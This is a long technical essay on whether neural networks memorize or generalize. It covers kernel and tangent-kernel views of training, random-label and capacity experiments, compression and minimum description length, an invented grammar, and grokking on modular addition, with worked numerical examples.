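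Even this exact result gives little support to the idea that a network predicts by looking up similar training examples. On a small three-class problem, a training example's contribution did not track its distance from the test input. Bell and colleagues concluded that most contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation, driven by a wide range of the data. Their networks were small, and matching the trained network's output on handwritten digits required averaging over about 200 points within each training step.

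A network also doesn't keep its examples, and Domingos counts it as an advantage that storage doesn't grow with their number. Examples that aren't stored separately may still be recoverable, however, which matters if they contain private data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs training data from a kernel method's outputs, using the fact that the learned function is a weighted combination of the examples' features.

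The theorem's greatest weakness as an argument for memorization is that it applies to every differentiable model trained by gradient descent, including a straight line fitted to a million points. If that line has memorized the points, then so has every other such model, and the word "memorized" can't distinguish between them. Counting compressed traces as exemplars has the same problem.

Recent work has extended the theorem without removing this difficulty. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves versions for the training methods engineers use in practice, including Adam, which trains on random batches of examples and adapts the step size for each weight. These formulas describe the average output over the random choices, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine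 Learning* (2026), also by Guo, He and Morel, adds a correction because an example's contribution also depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Guo and colleagues interpret the formulas as a kind of memory, in which training stores information about the data and prediction retrieves it by similarity, but this sense of "memory" is again broad enough to cover everything a network learns.

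### Fixed and learned similarity

What a kernel machine can do depends on where its kernel comes from. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler studied networks with infinitely many units in each layer and named the tangent kernel of these networks the neural tangent kernel. With suitable starting weights and step sizes, each weight in such a network barely changes during training, so the kernel stays the same. Researchers call this lazy training. The network then behaves like an ordinary kernel machine, and its measure of similarity is not learned from the data.

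In a network of ordinary size the kernel can change. Consider a model with two inputs and three weights, *f(x) = u(v<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)*. The tangent kernel for the inputs *x* and *z* is

*K<sub>t</sub>(x, z) = (v<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>)(v<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub>) + u<sup>2</sup>(x<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub>)*

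If *v<sub>1</sub>* and *v<sub>2</sub>* start out equal, the two features initially count equally. Suppose the correct answer depends only on the first feature, and training ends with *u* = 1, *v<sub>1</sub>* = 1 and *v<sub>2</sub>* = 0. The kernel is now *2x<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub>*, so the model has learned to count similarity in the first feature twice as much as similarity in the second.

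This is feature learning, which *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) describes as filtering out irrelevant information and keeping a concise summary of what matters for the task. A fixed kernel can't do this. If only one of a thousand pixels determines the answer and a kernel weights them all equally, the similarity it computes between two images will depend mostly on the other 999.

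Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues proved in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) that a large class of fixed kernels, including the neural tangent kernel of standard fully connected networks, does no better on new data than a linear model under certain conditions. The number of examples and the number of input features must grow in proportion, and the data must be spread out in every direction. They present the result mainly as a warning about these conditions, which are common in theoretical work, because real images and text are far more structured. Guo and colleagues report that in practice the best networks consistently outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by wide margins, which also suggests that fixed kernels leave something out.

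Some kernel machines also learn features. A recursive feature machine starts with an ordinary kernel, fits it to the data, and measures which changes in the input most affect the predictions. It then stretches the kernel along those directions and repeats. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) notes that kernel machines otherwise lack the ability to learn features, and *xRFM* (2025) applies the method to tabular data. A recursive feature machine still predicts with a sum over its examples, but it has learned something general about which features are relevant, so "memorizer" is a poor description even of some kernel machines.

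Because the kernel changes during training, the strong form of Domingos's doubts about representation learning is also hard to defend. He is right that the architecture limits which features a network can have. But the features it uses at the end of training depend on the data, and two networks with the same architecture can end up with very different measures of similarity.

### Predicting beyond the examples

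If networks only compare inputs with training examples, they should fail on inputs unlike any of those examples. Courtois and colleagues tested this by training a network to fill in the inside of a closed shape, given its outline. This task has a simple general solution. A program can move along each row of pixels and count how often it crosses the outline, and a pixel is inside the shape if the count is odd at that point.

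The network trained on 10,000 images, and its filled shapes overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8 percent. It also filled some intricate shapes it had never seen well. The overlap fell to 51 percent on an even more complicated shape, so the network had not learned the counting rule. Courtois and colleagues took this as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples.

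Their simpler experiments suggest the opposite. In one, the input was a row of 64 positions with two marks, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. Comparing rows by ordinary distance can't solve this, because two rows at the same distance from a third can have different answers. The network trained on 1,024 examples using plain gradient descent, the method the theorem covers most directly, and gave the right answer for all 2,016 possible inputs. About half of these were in the training data, so the test was not especially demanding. In another experiment, a network designed around the counting rule trained on rows with 10 marks and made almost no errors on rows with 20. Small changes to its design, such as a larger filter in one layer, prevented it from finding the solution.

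The kernel formula applies to plain gradient descent whether the network succeeds or fails, so it can't explain the difference. The experiments show that gradient descent often misses a general rule the network could represent, but they are weak evidence that a sum over examples can never amount to such a rule.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "interpolation". Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a strict geometric definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. A new input counts as interpolation if it is a weighted average of training inputs, with no negative weights, and as extrapolation otherwise. In the one-weight example, the input 1.5 would count as interpolation and the input 3 as extrapolation.

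With many features, almost every prediction on new data is extrapolation in this sense. For points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions, the number of examples needed to surround a new point grows roughly as 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d*. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern inside a trained image network that represents each picture with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, at least 90 percent of test images in each of three collections were averages of training images. When they kept 30, the share fell to 14 percent for handwritten digits and at most 1 percent for the two collections of photographs.

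This refutes the idea that networks succeed because new inputs lie between old ones, but it is not evidence that they have learned general rules. A training photograph with a little added noise can also fall outside the region, and a model could label it correctly by recognizing it as a near-copy. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) adds that test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie not far outside the region, at a distance of about 27 percent of its diameter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant but limited. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a bad guide to how well a model generalizes.

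### Looking up examples and removing them

Some language models do look up stored examples. In 2019 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced one called kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model". They ran an already trained model over its training text. For every position they stored the model's internal representation of the preceding words, together with the token that came next. Given a new context, kNN-LM finds the *k* stored contexts with the most similar representations and counts which tokens followed them, giving closer contexts more weight. It then mixes the result with the original model's prediction:

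*probability = λ × (probability from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) × (probability from the model)*

Suppose λ is 0.25, the model gives "Verona" a probability of 0.2 after some phrase, and the neighbours give it 0.8. The mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Adding the lookup improved predictions on Wikipedia text with no further training, and it helped most with rare patterns such as facts. If the original model had already been a perfect lookup table of its training data, a second table of the same data would have added little. The lookup also depends on what the model has learned, because the model's representations determine which contexts count as similar. Unlike an ordinary network, the table allows a single entry to be deleted exactly, although the underlying model may still retain something of it.

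For an ordinary network, influence functions offer an estimate of what removing an example would do. Statisticians developed the method for simpler models, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. It addresses the same question as counterfactual memorization, but without training hundreds of models. For a model that has reached the lowest point of its loss,

*change in f(x) if example i is removed ≈ ∇f(x) · H<sup>−1</sup> · ∇L<sub>i</sub>*

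The symbol ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to all the weights, *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on example *i*, and *H* is the curvature of the total loss. Where the loss is sharply curved, a small change in the weights restores the balance after an example is removed, so the estimate is smaller.

In the one-weight model, training to the end gives a weight of 1.2 and an output of 3.6 for the input 3. The curvature is 1<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup> = 5. The formula predicts that removing the first example would lower the output by 0.48, to 3.12, and that removing the second would raise it by 0.48, to 4.08. Retraining without the first example gives 3, which is close to the prediction. Retraining without the second gives 6, far from the predicted 4.08, because the formula assumes the curvature stays the same and the second example supplied four-fifths of it. One example among millions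 usually contributes far less to the curvature, which makes the assumption safer.

These estimates are also far more sensible than the path-kernel contributions of 24.72 and −21.12 after 100 steps. The path kernel divides the changes made during training among the examples, whereas an influence function estimates how the finished model would differ if an example had a different weight in training. Neither measures how much text or detail a model retains from an example.

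The method needs further approximations for large networks, because the curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to calculate, and because engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, and others have since used the method to study which documents influence answers to reasoning questions. A large influence from one document suggests that the output depends on that document in particular. Small influences from many documents are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a general rule from them or memorized a famous sentence that appears in thousands of them.

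## Random bits and an invented grammar: memorization measured as compression

Real text mixes grammar, facts and famous lines, which makes it hard to separate what a model has stored from what it has inferred. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network on data with no pattern. If coin flips determine the correct answers, no rule connects them, and a network that gets them all right must have stored them. Researchers can also invent a pattern, build data around it, and measure in bits how much a network learns beyond that pattern.

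### Labels drawn at random

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image networks on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. In one version of the data they replaced every label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might carry the label "truck". They changed nothing else about the networks or the training settings. These are their results, in percent, without the usual aids to generalization:

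| Network | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Simple network, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The networks learned practically all the random labels. On new photographs they were right about 10 percent of the time, the same as guessing among ten categories. Training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. The networks also learned labels for pictures of pure noise, and started learning them sooner than the random labels for photographs, perhaps because noise pictures differ more from one another. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels.

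Classical learning theory explains generalization by limits on what a model can fit. If a model can fit only simple patterns and it fits the training data, it has probably found a real pattern. The random-label results undermine this explanation, because networks that could fit random labels still generalized well when trained on true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalizes even though it isn't restricted to simple models. Engineers also use regularization, such as penalties on large weights, to discourage memorization. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped somewhat but that networks generalized without it.

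The experiment with random labels shows that networks could memorize real data, but not that they do. Memorizing the random labels also takes less storage than it may seem to. A random choice among ten labels takes log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.32 bits, so all 50,000 labels take about 166,000 bits. The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters, so it had to store an average of only about a tenth of a bit in each.

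### Real data are learned differently

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied that networks behave differently when there is a pattern to find. They defined memorization as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and compared this with training on real data. In one experiment they trained a network 100 times, each time from different random weights and for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images, the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When noise replaced the images, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. A network that stored each example separately would misclassify them all about equally often, so the easy examples are evidence of shared patterns.

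Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training. Nearly all of the random examples had large effects, compared with only a few of the real ones. Adding more examples lengthened training much more for noise than for real data, as one would expect if a new real photograph partly repeats information in earlier ones.

Researchers have concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. When some labels in a dataset are random, accuracy on held-out examples is high early in training. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, offers an explanation based on gradients. The gradients from a hundred correctly labelled images of frogs push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up, whereas with random labels they push in conflicting directions and largely cancel. The network therefore makes little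 progress on the random labels until it has learned what the correctly labelled examples have in common.

This is good evidence that networks do not treat real data as a list of unrelated items, but it doesn't show that they stop storing individual items once they have found a pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained on partly random labels both learned patterns and stored individual items. The networks fitted every wrong label, and their accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

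Training on noise is also an imperfect standard for pure memorization. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on randomly labelled photographs still learn properties of the photographs. Depending on the training settings, this made them better or worse at a later task with new images. When they did worse, it was because their later layers had become too specialized.

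### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues used random strings to measure how much a language model can store. Random strings contain no patterns to generalize, so the number of bits that training saves in encoding the data is the number the model has memorized. They trained models on larger and larger sets of strings. The number of memorized bits rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as the model's capacity.

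Suppose each string has 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. A token then takes 11 bits and a string takes 704. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,100 of these strings. If it trained on 50,000 strings, it could still hold only about 3.6 million bits, which could be about a tenth of the strings in full or partial information about many of them.

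They then trained models on ordinary text. According to the 2026 conference version of *How much can language models memorize?*, models memorize until their capacity is full, and unintended memorization then decreases as they begin to generalize. (The 2025 version called this point the start of "grokking", a term for sudden late generalization, but the newer abstract no longer uses the word.) The idea is that a model with room for every text can lower its loss by storing them all. Once the texts no longer fit, it can lower its loss further only by using patterns they share.

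Other researchers have obtained quite different capacities:

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, larger sets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented factual knowledge | 2 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | about 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 |

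Training time accounts for part of the variation. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found 2 bits for models trained on facts consisting of a name, an attribute and a value. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) notes that this figure requires 1,000 exposures to each fact and that 100 exposures give only 1 bit. Its own experiments used up to 40,000 exposures and a wide search for the best training settings. It argues that earlier studies underestimated how capacity grows because their models had too little training and tuning.

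Measured capacity also depends heavily on which parameters researchers count. Basareh and colleagues gave every person or place in their invented facts its own token, with its own row in an embedding table. Their largest set contained 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned them all had only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, so each would have had to store roughly 152 bits. A parameter is usually a number of 16 or 32 bits, so these parameters can't have held all the facts. With the embedding table included, the capacity was about 2.2 bits per parameter.

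Studies also differ in what they count as memorized. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some far more frequent than others. They counted all 100 bits of a string as memorized once a model predicted 90 percent of them correctly. If the errors could be anywhere, a copy that is 90 percent right conveys only about 53 bits, so this rule can overstate how much a model holds. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, instead added up the bits that small models saved on random labels, with a fixed training procedure. The 3.6 figure is therefore best read as a measurement of one family of models under one kind of training. The studies agree more closely on the order of magnitude, and most find that capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count.

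A model trained on random strings can learn a general skill for memorizing strings, even though the ones it has seen give no information about new ones. Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their strings with new random ones. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, but then rose much faster than it had the first time. The largest one-layer model memorized some new strings after seeing them once. The researchers traced part of this improvement to the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. The heads had learned to represent any string in a form that was easy to store, while later components held the particular strings. When the researchers put the old versions of those later components back into the finished model, it recovered some of the strings it had forgotten.

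### Short descriptions and regularities

Measuring knowledge in bits connects memorization to an older theory of learning. In 1978 the Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total description of the data:

*total length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model*

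A list of a million correct additions is long, but a short program that adds can supply the answers, so the list needs to contain only the pairs of numbers. The program captures a regularity in the list, and the space saved measures how much that regularity compresses it. A program that stored a table of all the answers would also shorten the list, but the table would lengthen the program by just as much.

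The same reasoning applies to random labels. Once a network has memorized 50,000 of them, describing the labels takes almost no bits beyond those that describe the network. But any full description of the network must contain the labels' 166,000 bits, so the total is no shorter. Writing out the weights of a network trained on true labels doesn't save bits either. At 32 bits each, the weights of the small Inception network take 53 million bits, over 300 times as many as the labels.

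A sender can avoid sending the weights by transmitting the labels one at a time, while the sender and receiver train identical networks on the labels sent so far. The sender encodes each new label using the network as it was before training on that label. A random label always takes 3.32 bits on average, however many came before it. If the network has learned to recognize frogs and gives the right label a probability of 0.8, that label takes only 0.32 bits. In 2018 Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method to show that deep networks can compress the labels of image collections substantially, despite their many parameters.

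The method works because a model can't keep saving bits on unseen random data by luck. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits. To save *k* bits on one of them, a model must give it a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, and because probabilities add up to 1, it can do this for at most 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> strings. A model fixed before a string is drawn at random can therefore save 10 bits or more on at most one string in 1,024, and it saves nothing on average. If a model does save bits on average on unseen data, the source of the data must have some regularity that the model has at least partly captured.

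However, the regularity can be very simple. A model that has learned only that *e* is the most common letter in English will save bits on new English books. The regularity can also be memorized text, as when a model that has stored *Romeo and Juliet* saves bits on a new book that quotes it. Compression of held-out data is strong evidence that a model has learned something that carries over, but it does not show how abstract what it learned is.

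Models can also fail to use a more elaborate pattern. Basareh and colleagues built sets of symmetric facts, in which if A was a sibling of B, then B was a sibling of A, so in principle a model needed to store only half of them. Models with well-chosen training settings learned these sets with fewer parameters than random sets of the same size. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, this advantage disappeared.

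### The blurry JPEG

In a February 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. The JPEG format shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and a program that opens the file fills in something plausible. In Chiang's account, ChatGPT similarly keeps most of the web's information but loses the exact words. Its paraphrases make the loss hard to notice, and its invented facts are like the smudges in a heavily compressed picture.

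Chiang accepted that compression can involve understanding, and argued that a program that grasped the rules of arithmetic could compress a file of sums better than any other. But ChatGPT at the time often got sums with large numbers wrong, which he took as a sign that it had not worked out the rules. This was reasonable evidence about one ability of a 2023 chatbot. Newer systems do such sums far more reliably, often by writing out the steps or running a calculator, so the example no longer supports his general conclusion.

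More fundamentally, the comparison gives too little weight to new text. A JPEG file is useful for reproducing one photograph, but a language model also predicts sentences nobody had written when it was trained. In a 2023 talk, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that compression itself explains this. A very good compressor given two collections of data together will use whatever they share to shorten the description of both, so learning to compress one can help with the other. The argument is convincing for an ideal compressor, but real training only approximates one, as the experiment with symmetric facts illustrates.

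Later in 2023, *Language Modeling Is Compression*, by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested the idea by using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. Chinchilla reduced image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4 percent. PNG, a format designed for images, managed 58.5 percent, and FLAC, designed for audio, managed 30.3 percent. A blurred copy of web text should be little help in compressing speech, so the model must have been using more general ways of finding patterns as it read each file. These percentages don't count the model's own parameters. When Delétang and colleagues included them, the total was far larger than the original files.

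Limited capacity is another reason not to take the metaphor too literally. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per token. That is too little for a readable copy of all the training text, even a very blurry one. A typical JPEG, by comparison, is around a tenth the size of the original file.

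But an average is a poor guide to any particular text. Storing a novel of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of English supplies, would take 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. Models do store some books this way. Nguyen and colleagues mention findings that commercial language models can recite much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* after a prompt of a few tokens. The JPEG comparison is therefore fair for texts a model has seen many times, but poor for its training data as a whole. Courts that compare models with compressed files in copyright cases are usually concerned with particular works rather than the training data as a whole.

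### A grammar with known code lengths

Wang and colleagues invented a language for which they could calculate the value of the general rule exactly. It has 60 tokens, ten in each of the categories A, B, C, D, E and U. Every string has the form UABCDE or ABCDEU. There are 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 ways to fill the ABCDE part, called the core, and 20 ways to add a U token to it, so the language has two million strings.

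A model that has learned only the 60 tokens needs 6 × log<sub>2</sub> 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a string. A model that has learned the grammar needs 1 bit for the position of U and log<sub>2</sub> 10 bits for each of the six tokens. That is 20.93 bits in total, or 14.51 fewer per string.

The researchers trained on 50,000 of the cores in all their versions, which gave a million strings, exactly half the language. They kept other cores back for testing. A model that knew the complete list of training strings would have to choose among one million possibilities instead of two million, so its code would be only one bit shorter:

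| What the model knows | Bits per training string |
|---|---|
| the 60 tokens | 35.44 |
| the grammar | 20.93 |
| the grammar and every training string | 19.93 |

No model can average fewer than 19.93 bits per training string. Learning the grammar provides almost all of the possible reduction, and memorizing which strings occurred removes at most one bit per string. The number of bits needed for a held-out string has no upper limit. If a model assigns such a string a probability a thousand times lower than the grammar implies, the string takes 10 more bits.

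Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes. Early in training, the code lengths for familiar and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. In the smallest model, they stayed close to that value. In the middle one, the code lengths for familiar strings later dropped below it, while those for held-out strings rose above it. The gap grew much wider in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave almost every familiar string a higher probability than almost every held-out one. The middle model ranked a familiar string above a held-out one about 88 percent of the time, and the smallest did so only slightly more often than chance. Repeating the experiment with two other random splits of the data gave the same pattern.

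A rough calculation suggests why size made this difference. Someone who already knows the grammar needs about 100,000 bits to list which half of the 100,000 cores occurred in training, one yes-or-no choice per core. By the usual count for this design, the models had around 2,000, 30,000 and 210,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest could hold about 7 percent of the list, the middle one about all of it, and the largest seven times as much. At Song and Ye's lower figure of 0.785 bits, the middle model could hold less than a quarter of the list, and the largest could still hold more than the whole list.

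In the invented grammar, any token from category M could come before any token from category N, and any P token could come before any Q token. In a related experiment, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the M tokens and of the P tokens, then fed the models artificial tokens from points along the line between the two averages. After a few hundred training steps, the models predicted N after artificial tokens near the M end and Q after those near the P end, and their predictions changed gradually in between. The models had learned something about regions of the embedding space that contained no real token. After very long training, this structure had disappeared in the largest model. It still predicted the right category after most real M tokens but no longer predicted N after an artificial token at the M average, because that average had become less useful to it than what it had stored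 about each token separately.

### Which comes first

Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence against the order in Morris and colleagues' account, where models fill their capacity before they generalize. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models generalized first and memorized later. Kapatsinski saw a similar order in GPT-2, which learned the tendencies of whole groups of contexts before those of individual contexts. Arpit and colleagues also saw a similar order in image networks.

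The two claims are less opposed than they appear. Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training. A million strings at 35.44 bits each come to about 35 million bits, far beyond the capacity of even their largest model. On Morris and colleagues' account, models trained on far more data than they can store should generalize, and these did. The results count against the stronger claim that a model must fill its capacity with individual strings before it generalizes.

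The early part of training was also a weak test of memorization. At 128 strings per step, a full pass through the training data took about 7,800 steps. The comparison between familiar and held-out strings began at step 5,000, before the models had seen any string twice. They showed little preference for strings they had seen once, which is unsurprising. However, each core had already appeared several times with different U tokens, so the models had some opportunity to memorize cores.

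Song and Ye supply more direct evidence against the requirement of a full memory. They trained small models on a type of arithmetic with a fixed set of possible answers. Some models had enough estimated capacity to store every training answer, yet they learned to solve held-out problems without any delay. The researchers explain this by speed. A model takes whichever route is faster under its training conditions, and memorizing is slow when the data would fill much of its capacity. In their formula for random labels,

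*passes needed to memorize ≈ 12.07 × exp(11.1 × share of capacity the data would fill)*

a model that the data would fill to a tenth needs about 37 passes, and one that they would fill to a half needs about 3,100. This makes a general rule more attractive long before the memory is full. The formula is a fit to small models and has no derivation behind it, so the numbers should not be applied to large language models.

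Models trained on natural text may learn in yet another order. Eichin and colleagues found that the Pythia models memorized many passages early, before or alongside basic grammar. Some passages in web text recur thousands of times, and a model can learn them as quickly as a rule. In the invented grammar, every string occurred equally often.

### Choosing the general pattern

All these measurements of memorization subtract what a general pattern explains, so someone has to decide what the general pattern is. Even the invented grammar allows two answers. Wang and colleagues take the full grammar as the true process, which makes the last bit of compression memorization. But the program that produced the training data also selected 50,000 cores. If that selection counts as part of the process, a model that reaches 19.93 bits has learned the process perfectly, and its failure on the other cores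 is correct behaviour. The researchers' choice is more sensible, because they made the selection at random and wanted to know whether models learned the categories. But that reason depends on their purpose, which can't be determined from the million strings.

For ordinary text, the choice of reference model can greatly change the measured amount of memorization. Suppose a model needs 40 bits to encode a sentence. It appears to have memorized up to 20 bits if the reference model needs 60, but only up to 2 if a better reference needs 42. A reference that has itself memorized the sentence might need only 5 bits, in which case the first model appears to have memorized nothing, although its parameters and output are unchanged. Comparisons between two models remain informative if researchers use the same reference for both. An absolute claim that a model has memorized a given number of bits of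 a novel is much less reliable.

A better reference model would not remove the problem entirely, because languages contain regularities of every size. English speakers say "strong tea" and "heavy rain", though grammar also allows "powerful tea" and "weighty rain". A model's preference for "strong tea" would count as memorization if the reference contained only grammar, but as knowledge of English if it also contained the habits of English speakers.

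## Modular addition: from a stored table to an algorithm

Arithmetic has exact rules, so it avoids the problem of choosing a general pattern. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where four hours after 10:00 is 2:00. With a small modulus (12 for a clock), every possible sum fits in a table. Researchers can train a network on part of the table and hold out the rest. The network can reproduce the training part by storing each answer, but it has to find the rule to fill in the rest reliably. The task is also small enough for researchers to work out what a trained network calculates.

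### A late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on tables for addition, division and other operations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 12 comes after 11. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps, but it improved very little on the held-out half until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect there only after close to a million. They named this late jump grokking.

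The delay typically occurs when the training data are barely sufficient. When networks train on more of the table, training and held-out accuracy rise closer together in time. On some tables, including the one for *x<sup>3</sup> + xy<sup>2</sup> + y*, networks trained on up to 95 percent of the entries did not generalize within 100,000 steps. That table follows a short formula, but a network that never finds the formula has to treat the answers as if they were random.

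### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, or about 3,830. It soon answered all the training sums correctly, and its accuracy on the held-out sums rose to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers then worked out how the trained network computes the sums.

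The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face. For a modulus *P*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 360° × *k* ÷ *P*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

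*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)*

It then scores every possible answer *c*:

*score of c = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)*

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

In 5 + 4 modulo 7 with a frequency of 1, each unit corresponds to 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

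With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers would score almost the same as the correct one. The network solves this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its two neighbours score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 percent. They also found that 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer each closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas left accuracy unchanged. These experiments identify the network's general method, which high held-out accuracy alone can't do.

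### The algorithm forms before the jump

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They used two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to use the algorithm for answers it previously took from the stored table.

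| Passes through the data | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network therefore memorized the table first, then built the algorithm over the next 8,000 passes. Its performance on held-out inputs hardly changed until the end, when training removed what was left of the table and performance jumped. For most of that time, a test on held-out inputs would not have detected the general method forming in the weights.

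A practical drawback of progress measures is that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when a jump would happen.

### Why the algorithm replaces the table

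A network that already knows every training answer seems to have no reason to change. The usual explanation involves weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

*total loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)*

Here *α* sets the strength of the penalty. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between two circuits, the table and the algorithm, where a circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular calculation. A network can lower its prediction loss further by making its correct answers more confident, but this takes larger weights, which increase the penalty. Training therefore strengthens whichever circuit produces more confidence for the same total weight, and weakens the other. The table needs more weight for every answer it stores, whereas the algorithm handles new answers without additional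 weight.

In an invented example, the table needs 1 unit per answer and the algorithm always needs 1,000. The table therefore needs fewer units for 500 training examples, while the algorithm needs fewer for 3,000. Even with 3,000 examples, the network learns the table first if it is quicker to learn, which delays generalization. Varma and colleagues saw no grokking in a simulation where both circuits were equally quick to learn.

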